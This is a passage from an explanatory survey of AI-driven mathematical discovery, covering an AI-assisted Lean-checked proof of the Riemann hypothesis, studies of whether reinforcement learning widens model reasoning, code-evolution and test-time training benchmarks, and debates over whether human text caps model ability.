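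The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The difficulty is in the first, which adapts a technique that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The technique limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each point many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so in a simple case where it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

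Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because detecting them requires differentiation and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The proof uses theta lifts to imitate them. A theta lift turns an automorphic form (a function with many symmetries) into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in a chain stands in for one more repeat of a zero.

Maier says Alpöge credits Claude with this whole idea. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, however, Alpöge credits Claude only with suggesting that a sum of length X needs a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand lifts for a sum of length one million.

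The first step also draws on several large theories. They include the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects automorphic forms with the symmetries of equations, and Iwasawa theory, which studies arithmetic in infinite towers of number systems. According to Quanta Magazine, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

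The proof belongs in at least the third grade of this reference's novelty scale because it settles an open question. Its long chains of theta lifts may be a new method, and the proof would reach the fourth grade if other mathematicians used them on other problems.

### Towards a readable account

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages a day later, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which corresponds to the first step above, and two estimates that follow from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

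*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a shorter derivation that uses only primes that stay prime in a larger number system. For example, 3 stays prime if one allows i, the square root of −1, but 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Holtz also shows that it is enough to consider the sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, and so on. The paper does not derive the key arithmetic bound either, so after two weeks of work the end of the argument was readable, but the hardest part had a complete proof only in Lean.

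On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Whether an unexplained proof adds to knowledge

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this standard, millions of lines that nobody can follow are not a proof. Buzzard accepts the theorem but sees a similar lack of understanding: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

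A week before the release, Benjamin Friedman made a related point about OpenAI's theorems in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but considers believing them basically an appeal to authority until a person has studied the argument firsthand.

Others put certainty first. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, wrote in October, before the Riemann proof, that what matters in mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization" (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Mathematicians had also relied on theorems that no single person understood. According to Quanta Magazine, one of these is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages.

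A proof released on the same day shows why reliability matters. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, written without AI and meant for people to read, also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) states that readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft about eight hours after it appeared. It may be wrong, whereas Alpöge's code is correct, though almost unreadable.

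People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Lean users have already combined Alpöge's theorem with an earlier formalization to prove Robin's inequality. By this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than 1.781 · n · ln ln n, where 1.781 is rounded. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. The inequality fails for 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, above the limit of about 19,237. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether it was true.

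The proof has therefore added to what people know, even on a strict view of what counts as an explanation. Many results that assumed the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption. De Toffoli and Duede's objection is stronger against the idea that the code alone has given mathematicians the understanding they hoped a proof would bring.

Tao expects it to take some time for mathematicians to understand the proof, but points out that in this case they can at least ask a human author for help. In a lecture before the release, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about explanation, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Aaronson thinks people will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

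*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) is more hopeful that unreadable proofs have readable equivalents. Letovsky, who studied how programmers understand code, suggests that a proof becomes easier to follow as it gets shorter, provided it can refer to a shared library of familiar concepts. Much of the first version was unnecessary, since it was quickly reduced from 17 million lines to 76,000. But length cannot be the only consideration, because Sernau and colleagues also published a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, that was meant to be more readable.

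## Experiments that separate the model, the search and the checker

The Riemann proof came from a trained model, a long search, a mathematician's guidance and Lean, and nobody has reported repeating the work with one of these removed. Researchers can run such tests on smaller models and problems that need less compute. They have compared models before and after reinforcement learning, searches with and without evolution, and a model trained to imitate people with those people.

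### Pass@k and the limit of the base model

After reinforcement learning against a checker, a model gets more answers right on the first try. It may have learned to solve new problems, or only become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should lose its lead as k grows, because the base model eventually finds the same answers.

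Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning to compare open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On a set of undergraduate science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

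A made-up case with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to 0.05 per cent, so average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model has only a 12 per cent chance of solving B, so average pass@256 drops from nearly 100 to 56 per cent.

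The mathematics checkers checked only final answers, so the base models could have been guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound derivation. The researchers also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect new ability when training adds some.

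They concluded that the training methods of the time did not take a model beyond its base, but left open whether much more training would. They checked on only two problems whether the base model was likely to produce the trained model's solutions.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a version of this pattern mathematically. In Liu's setup, a language model picks from a fixed list of strategies, and training multiplies the probability of strategy j by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ measures the amount of training. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, strategies with low average success become less likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, every gain in pass@1 makes the model less likely to solve at least one problem. This trade-off can disappear if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every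 problem.

Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This follows largely from the assumptions, because the list of strategies never grows and training multiplies each strategy's probability, so a strategy that starts at zero stays at zero. The theorem explains why a trained model can do worse at large k, but it can't show that training never produces a new strategy.

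### Training that went beyond the starting model

Training tends to stay close to what a model can already do. This is partly because, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out, a model has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails and gets the same reward. AlphaProof's variants of a single problem were one way around this, since some of them were easier.

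Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit instead. They adapted puzzles from a 2010 computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen either the language or the puzzles in training. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the chosen puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward taught it nothing. The team then trained it in two stages:

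1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This moved the model off zero, but fewer than 1 per cent of its programs passed every test.
2. The reward switched to pass or fail. For about 450 training steps the success rate stayed below 1 per cent, then it climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

In this case, training clearly took the model past anything that 128 attempts could reach. Researchers who stopped the second stage after 400 steps would have reported failure. But the new skill had limits. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and with combinations of skills they had practised separately, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

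Other studies have found different results on how well models combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 30 from 2, 3 and 6 with (2 + 3) × 6. After training, models could handle longer lists of numbers than they had practised on, and new arrangements of brackets. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, training on two mathematical skills separately often did not help with problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It used artificial tasks, which let the researchers control everything the model had seen. Skills carried over to rare settings only if the initial training had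 included at least a few examples of those settings.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply directly to Yue and colleagues. They argue that pass@256 can fall even when training has produced real gains. During training, the model usually makes about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts would then almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can crowd out other ways of solving problems.

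The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems from three test collections. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of the 70 gains are due to luck. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts will usually go unsolved in one batch of 256, but it has a fair chance of being solved in the next. Only three of the 70 had five or more correct answers, which is roughly the number that makes chance an unlikely explanation. The losses are better established, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

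Chen and colleagues then designed a training method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. In a 30-problem competition, the trained model solved 19 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model. On three other problem collections, it scored within half a percentage point of the base model. These results are good evidence that training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence that training widens that range is weaker, because they ran each method only once.

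### The evidence from late 2026

The newest studies still give mixed results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right immediately afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

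*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent after training, and treats this as the same crossover that Yue and colleagues found. But the test had 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem.

The strongest result on the other side is in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. The trained model was ahead at every k up to 256. Of 300 problems, 33 were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only before it:

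| Solved within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
| Only by the model after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Only by the model before it | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

The lead shrank from 13.0 percentage points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so the starting model might close more of the gap with thousands of attempts. That model had already been trained on worked examples, unlike the base models in most of the other studies.

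The design of the reward seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a chosen behaviour about 0.5 per cent of the time. Training with pass-or-fail rewards did not teach it the behaviour, but rewarding each correct step raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that developers separate three goals that a single reward now serves: keeping rare but useful solutions, making good solutions more reliable, and finding new ones.

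Ordinary pass-or-fail training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Giving partial credit, including easier problems or training for longer can also teach it to solve some problems that it would not have solved before in hundreds of attempts. These experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind the 2026 proofs, and none shows how the balance between these two effects changes with model size.

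The distinction between giving a model a new ability and making it succeed more often with one it already has also matters less for discovery than it might seem from the debate. If training raises the chance of a successful attempt from one in a million to one in a hundred, the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of success falls from about three million to about three hundred. The base model could already produce the solution, but without the training nobody might ever have run enough attempts to find it.

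### Code evolution against repeated sampling

In FunSearch's own tests, no run succeeded without evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether elaborate evolutionary systems still earn their complexity. They chose nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve itself is not public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type with dozens of settings, and compared it with two much simpler methods:

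- **Repeated sampling** asks the model for a program many times, independently, and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour programs with high scores.

All three methods used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. The table shows five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

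| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of an autoconvolution | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
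| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The kissing problem is a reason not to read too much into the draw, because no $20 search came close to 592 spheres, the record before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison can't show which of its advantages mattered. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. Their results show that evolution adds little to a short, cheap search, but not how much it adds to a long one.

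The choice of evolutionary system may also matter little. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), three such systems, including ShinkaEvolve, ended with nearly the same accuracy on an unrelated prediction task.

ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing depended on the wording of the prompt. Its standard prompt includes hints from experts, such as putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. All three runs with the hints reached the best known value, compared with one of three runs with a plain description of the problem. If two systems are compared and only one gets such hints, the advantage from human knowledge will look like the result of a better search.

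Restating the problem produced an even larger gain. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality, a problem in analysis, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues themselves rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same model and budget as before, all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times the size of AlphaEvolve's.

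This fits the FunSearch results, where the largest gain on cap sets came after people restricted the search to symmetric sets. People widened what the program searched through in the earlier case and narrowed it in FunSearch. A system that only rewrites code within a fixed problem statement cannot make either change by itself.

### Training on a single open problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combined search with training on the one problem to be solved. The method, TTT-Discover, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted the model's parameters before the next round. A run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

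TTT-Discover differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. First, ordinary training raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one outstanding solution, so TTT-Discover weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score and a larger β gives the best attempts more influence. With β = 10, a solution that scores 1.0 counts about 2.7 times as much as one that scores 0.9. Second, TTT-Discover starts most attempts from an earlier solution. It chooses these starting points by the best result each has led to, with a bonus for those it has rarely used.

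The runs set several records:

- **Erdős's overlap problem.** The bound fell from 0.380924 to 0.380876, a gain at least 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The new function has 600 steps and is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's had 95 and was symmetric.
- **The autoconvolution problem.** The bound fell from 1.50314 to 1.50287, with a function of 30,000 steps.
- **Code for graphics chips.** On one chip, a program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition.
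- **A past programming contest.** The program scored 567,062 points, just above the winner's 566,997. The search had started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth.

TTT-Discover did not beat the best known result on a second autoconvolution problem, and it only matched the records for packing circles. In another chip competition, its programs were no faster than the best human entry.

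The team also tested repeated sampling without training, using the same model and the same 25,600 attempts. On the overlap problem, it reached 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's result and closed more than a third of the gap between that result and the new record. On the autoconvolution problem, it didn't reach the old human record. Training therefore mattered much more for some problems than for others.

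Another experiment on the chip code separated the effect of training from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training during the search | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favouring the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Raising the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
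| Favouring the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Only the version that combined training with reuse beat the human record. Training alone achieved almost nothing, and reuse alone stalled well short of the record. The training objective also mattered, since training to raise the average score barely helped. The table covers one task with one run per version, so the size of the gaps matters more than the exact times.

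The comparison does not necessarily contradict the finding that simple sampling rivals evolution, because sequential sampling also shows the model earlier programs, although it does not select them by score. Reusing earlier programs may matter more for chip code, where one improvement can build on another, than for a problem that a standard optimization program nearly solves in one go.

These records are still limited by what the scores measure. Organisers of the chip competition confirmed that the program met the rules but noted that it stores some numbers at low precision, which could cause errors in larger calculations. TTT-Discover also improved a standard score for cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed that result, cautioned that a better score may not lead to better biological insights.

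TTT-Discover needs a graded score, and its team calls extending it to pass-or-fail problems the most important next step. Other groups have continued to work on graded problems. By September 2026 a public collection of records listed 0.380871 for the overlap problem, according to a search log in *EvoDuet* (2026). *CURIO* (2026) sets 0.38080 as its target and puts the exact scoring program in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to guess what counts as better. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a model across 371 optimization tasks instead of one.

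### An imitator that beats its chess teachers

All the methods described so far use a checker. Zhang and colleagues tested what imitation can do without one. They proved that a model that copies a group of players exactly cannot outperform the best of them. Whether a model can exceed this limit depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how it chooses among its options. At temperature 1, it follows the probabilities it has learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the most likely option every time.

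The three players described earlier find the best move 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are scattered over many different moves, the best move is still the most common one, and a low-temperature imitator will always play it, as in a majority vote. But if every player in a group made the same mistake 60 per cent of the time, their low-temperature imitator would make it every time.

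The same thing can happen when players have different strengths. Suppose one player plays openings perfectly and endgames at random, and another does the reverse. In an opening position with 20 legal moves, averaging their move probabilities gives the best move 52.5 per cent and each of the others 2.5 per cent. A model that imitates this average at low temperature would play both phases perfectly, which neither player can do.

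Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games. Each model's training data included only games between players below a certain rating. The models learned only to predict the next character in a record, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or the position on the board. The team then measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

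| Highest rating in the training games | Result at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rose to around 1,500 |
| 1,300 | Rose to around 1,500 |
| 1,500 | Did not exceed 1,500 |

Lowering the temperature of the first model raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, probably those where a weak player might lose the game by making a mistake.

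The third model's failure fits the theory. Stronger players' games had less variety in the positions the team could compare, so there were fewer scattered errors to cancel. The team considers this the likely reason for the failure, but did not confirm it by training a model on more varied games at the same level.

The 2024 experiment showed that a model trained by imitation can outperform every one of its sources. But a rating of 1,500 is far below the ratings of the best human players, and Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues later called this cancelling of errors skill denoising and described two other ways a model can surpass its sources. Skill selection means relying on whichever source is competent in each area, as in the example of openings and endgames. Skill generalization means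 going beyond the skills that any source displayed. In their simulations with artificial experts, varied training data helped models surpass their sources.

A low temperature works against discovery because it makes the model produce common moves more often and eliminates rare ones. Systems such as FunSearch need a model that keeps producing unusual candidates.

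## How new the results are, and what they say about a ceiling set by human text

The nine cases differ in how they used a checker, in what people contributed and in how new the results were:

| Case | Checker | When it acted | What people did | Closeness to existing methods | Have others built on it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Program that builds and counts the set | On every candidate | Wrote the skeleton, recognised the symmetry | Close relative of Hill's 112-point set | Yes, in later cap set records | 2; the symmetry arguably 4 |
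| AlphaEvolve | Scoring programs and simulators | On every candidate | Wrote and adjusted the evaluators | Improved versions of standard searches | Yes, a rational 48-multiplication scheme | 2 |
| AlphaProof | Lean | At every tactic, in training and in use | Translated the contest problems | Known theorems and tactics | Not on the olympiad proofs | 1; 3 for later open problems |
| 2025 olympiad | None for the two gold-scoring language models, Lean for two other systems | Throughout, where used | Set the problems, graded the written proofs | Familiar techniques | No | 1 |
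| Erdős problems | Lean or none | Usually on a finished argument | Fixed what the problems meant, searched the literature | Often very close | Yes, for the unit distance problem | 3 where new; unit distance 4 |
| Cryptography and elliptic curves | Direct computation | On the finished answer | Posed the problems, managed the work | Mostly known methods; unclear for the curves | None reported | 3; 2 for the curves |
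| Navier–Stokes | Lean | On the finished proof | Moved agents and ideas between groups | Completes a published strategy | None reported | 3 |
| October 2026 release | Lean, for over a third of the manuscripts | On the finished proof | Chose the problems | Mostly new combinations | Yes, for the 7/8 theorem | Mostly 3; 2 for the matrix exponent; local smoothing perhaps 4 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | At least on the finished proof | One mathematician guided the work | Adapts Stepanov's technique, using several large theories | On the theorem, not yet on the method | At least 3 |

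### The contested grades

The second grade covers better values for known quantities, which can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Davis calculated that AlphaEvolve's 593rd sphere narrowed the range of possible answers to the kissing problem by 0.36 per cent, but added that mathematicians have sometimes been excited by much smaller gains.

Most of the doubtful cases concern the fourth grade, a new method that others take up. Using a theorem doesn't count as taking up the method behind it. Lean users derived Robin's inequality from the Riemann hypothesis without needing the chains of theta lifts in the hypothesis's proof, so their work doesn't raise that proof's grade. The unit distance proof is a stronger candidate for the fourth grade because people have already reused its ideas.

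A search system can also come into wider use without its results having much influence. Davis reports that Jordan Ellenberg and others applied FunSearch to two further classes of problems, after serious programming work to make it usable by mathematicians. By contrast, DeepMind conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because the company could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. People invented FunSearch, so its wider use is no evidence that the cap sets it found were new in kind.

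The scale puts recent work at a disadvantage because others have had less time to reuse it. Mathematicians have had three years to reuse FunSearch's symmetry but only two weeks to try the theta lifts, so it means little that nobody has yet used the lifts elsewhere. Fame also doesn't affect the grade. The Navier–Stokes problem carried a million-dollar prize, but its proof completes a published strategy, so it gets the same grade as the far more obscure Erdős problem 728.

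### From constructions to general proofs

People chose the problems in all nine cases, and as far as anyone can tell, the systems relied heavily on methods people had published. The cases differ most in what the systems had to produce.

A cap set, a matrix scheme or a list of rational points is a construction, a single object that a program can test. A general proof, such as the one for local smoothing, covers infinitely many cases and is hard to score while incomplete. A cap set of 500 points is measurably better than one of 490, but a proof with one gap may be nearly finished or worthless.

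AlphaProof avoided this problem by having Lean check every tactic, but the model behind the October release had to select on its own which partial arguments to develop further.

The number of attempts per success also fell. Four of FunSearch's 140 runs found a 512-point cap set. If each run used about a million samples, that is one success per 35 million samples. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or about one in eleven. The units are very different, since a FunSearch sample is a few lines of code and an attempt at one of OpenAI's problems could last for hours and include many abandoned ideas. Still, much of the search had moved from a database outside the model to the model's own reasoning.

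FunSearch's record may not show that its model got past the imitation ceiling, because a mediocre source of ideas with an excellent filter could have produced it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their model in roughly those terms. That explanation fits the October proofs badly because, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, no program filtered the model's ideas while it worked. Checkers may still have been important during training.

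### What training rewards

The argument for the ceiling assumes that training a model to predict text rewards it only for matching what people write. That is true of a base model, but AlphaProof and the language models that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 were also trained with reinforcement learning.

In FunSearch, the scoring program rewarded candidates by selecting which ones the model would see again, although the model itself did not learn from its results. So even when the premise is true of a model, it can be false of the system that contains it.

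### Why prediction can be harder than writing

The chess experiment is a counterexample to the next premise, that a model that matches what people write can do no better than the best of them. The models in that experiment cancelled out their teachers' scattered mistakes. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects more generally that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

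One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write "8,051, 83, 97", a person only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model given "8,051" has to factor it to predict what follows. The smaller factor must be one of the 24 primes up to 89. The penalty is ln 24, or about 3.2, for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 24, and almost zero for a model that can factor. Training therefore favours the ability to factor, even though the writer didn't need it.

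The same applies to the results section of a scientific paper. The researchers copied their numbers from an experiment, but a model has to predict how the experiment came out. A model that can predict human mistakes also need not be prone to them, just as an actor can predict and perform someone's errors without sharing them.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised two objections. The first was that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular network will reach. Yudkowsky concedes this for products of large primes, which no GPT model was going to factor. The second was to his claim that the training task is harder than being a human. A reviewer argued that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since more intelligent people do it better, and that Yudkowsky had retreated to the weaker claim that human ability is not enough to solve the training task.

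The weaker claim is enough for the argument against a ceiling. It shows that the pressure to improve doesn't stop at human level, but it doesn't show that any model has passed that level.

A model may also have an ability without using it. A perfect predictor that continues an average student's proof would write what an average student writes, including the mistakes. If training on text does give a model abilities beyond those of the writers, bringing them out may require something else, such as a suitable prompt or reinforcement learning.

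Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares models with people, who predict their next sensation in the same sense that models predict the next token. The comparison is a useful warning against inferring a learner's limits from its training task, but it doesn't show where those limits are.

### How old text can lead to new results

The remaining premise, that the training text contains no example of a discovery nobody has yet written down, is true. It would mean that models can't make discoveries if they could only reproduce whole texts they had seen. But a proof consists of many steps, and each can be familiar even when the sequence is new.

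Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model has a 50 per cent chance of choosing each one correctly, independently of the others. The model will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 80 per cent, it will produce the proof about once in 87 attempts. This can happen even if nobody has written the proof before and the training uses entirely different problems.

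Human text could still set a limit if one step requires an idea so unlike the training text that the model would not produce it in any practical number of attempts.

Silver and Sutton illustrate such a limit by imagining systems trained on human thought from different periods. A system trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton write that without that contact with the world, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

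AlphaZero is the best precedent for Silver and Sutton's view. It learned by playing against itself, and they credit it with strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaProof supports their view for mathematics, though it also learned from human proofs.

The mathematical cases are good evidence that feedback from a formal system can lead a model to mathematical results that humans had not recorded. But none of them involved discovering anything about the physical world, so they don't test whether such a model would have moved from Newton's mechanics to quantum theory.

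### The best defence of a ceiling

Someone who believes that human text sets a ceiling can accept all nine results and still argue that human thought limits the systems. They then have to explain the results by what people supplied.

One explanation is that the systems only recombine human methods. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) credits Matthew Ballard with observing that AI had so far solved problems it could solve "by cobbling together available techniques". Today's models were trained on the whole mathematical literature and don't tire, so they can try a huge number of variations. Avigad thinks that rewarding a chain of moves only for its final success produces "superhuman cleverness" but may not produce creativity or larger strategy.

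Avigad's counterexample is a lecture from the 1850s in which Bernhard Riemann introduced the general notion of a manifold, which later became essential to Einstein's general relativity. A learning system at the time could not have learned from any reward that Riemann's choices were good, because their benefits were diffuse and took decades to appear.

Avigad's essay appeared on 5 October 2026, the day before OpenAI's mass release and six weeks before the Riemann proof. Those later results make its description look less complete, since the theta lifts and the equation behind local smoothing may be new methods. But they don't refute it, because neither method has yet proved useful elsewhere, and neither is a new concept on the scale of a manifold.

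However, recombination is weak evidence that human text sets a ceiling on knowledge. The answer to the unit distance problem was not in the human record, even if its ingredients were, and most human theorems also combine existing techniques. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers a rare comparison between models and experts, though in AI research rather than mathematics. A model labelled 540 solutions designed by AI systems and found none with a component missing from the literature. The human experts' solutions had no such components either. Of the experts' solutions, 20 per cent followed a standard recipe, 72 per cent combined published components and 8 per cent modified one. The tasks were short and left little room for invention, but the results show that a lack of invention doesn't by itself separate models from experts.

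The defender can also point out that people chose the problems. Choosing well involves judging that a question is interesting and probably within reach. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, compares AI to a high-speed train, which carries a mathematician a long way but doesn't choose the destination. How people formulate a problem matters too, as Gideoni and colleagues found with the uncertainty inequality.

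The human choice of problems accounts for much of FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's success, but not for the results on famous problems. Anyone could have chosen the Riemann hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians did, but knowing that it was worth proving had not given any of them a proof. Because humans chose the problems, the results don't show whether a model could decide for itself which questions deserve years of work.

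The most serious defence of the ceiling is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Guo lists seven strengths of AI tools, from finding counterexamples to formal verification, and finds that in all of them a candidate "can be tested, compared, or rejected". On this account, the nine cases come from the one kind of intellectual work where a machine can practise without limit and without waiting for real-world results. The ceiling may then still hold for most other work. Testing this requires evidence from tasks where answers are hard to check.

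### Work without a cheap checker

Choosing experiments is a natural place to look, because a researcher must choose which idea to test before knowing the result. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second, fixed model wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

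They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. The main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score, so if the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

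The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 14.6 months, so most of the recent gain was in reaching a good result quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness that matters for science. The strongest human researchers measured how much a result varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

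TasteVal is a test of judgement, but it still has a cheap checker. In the main experiment, models could see a score for each solution, usually within ten minutes. To measure how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

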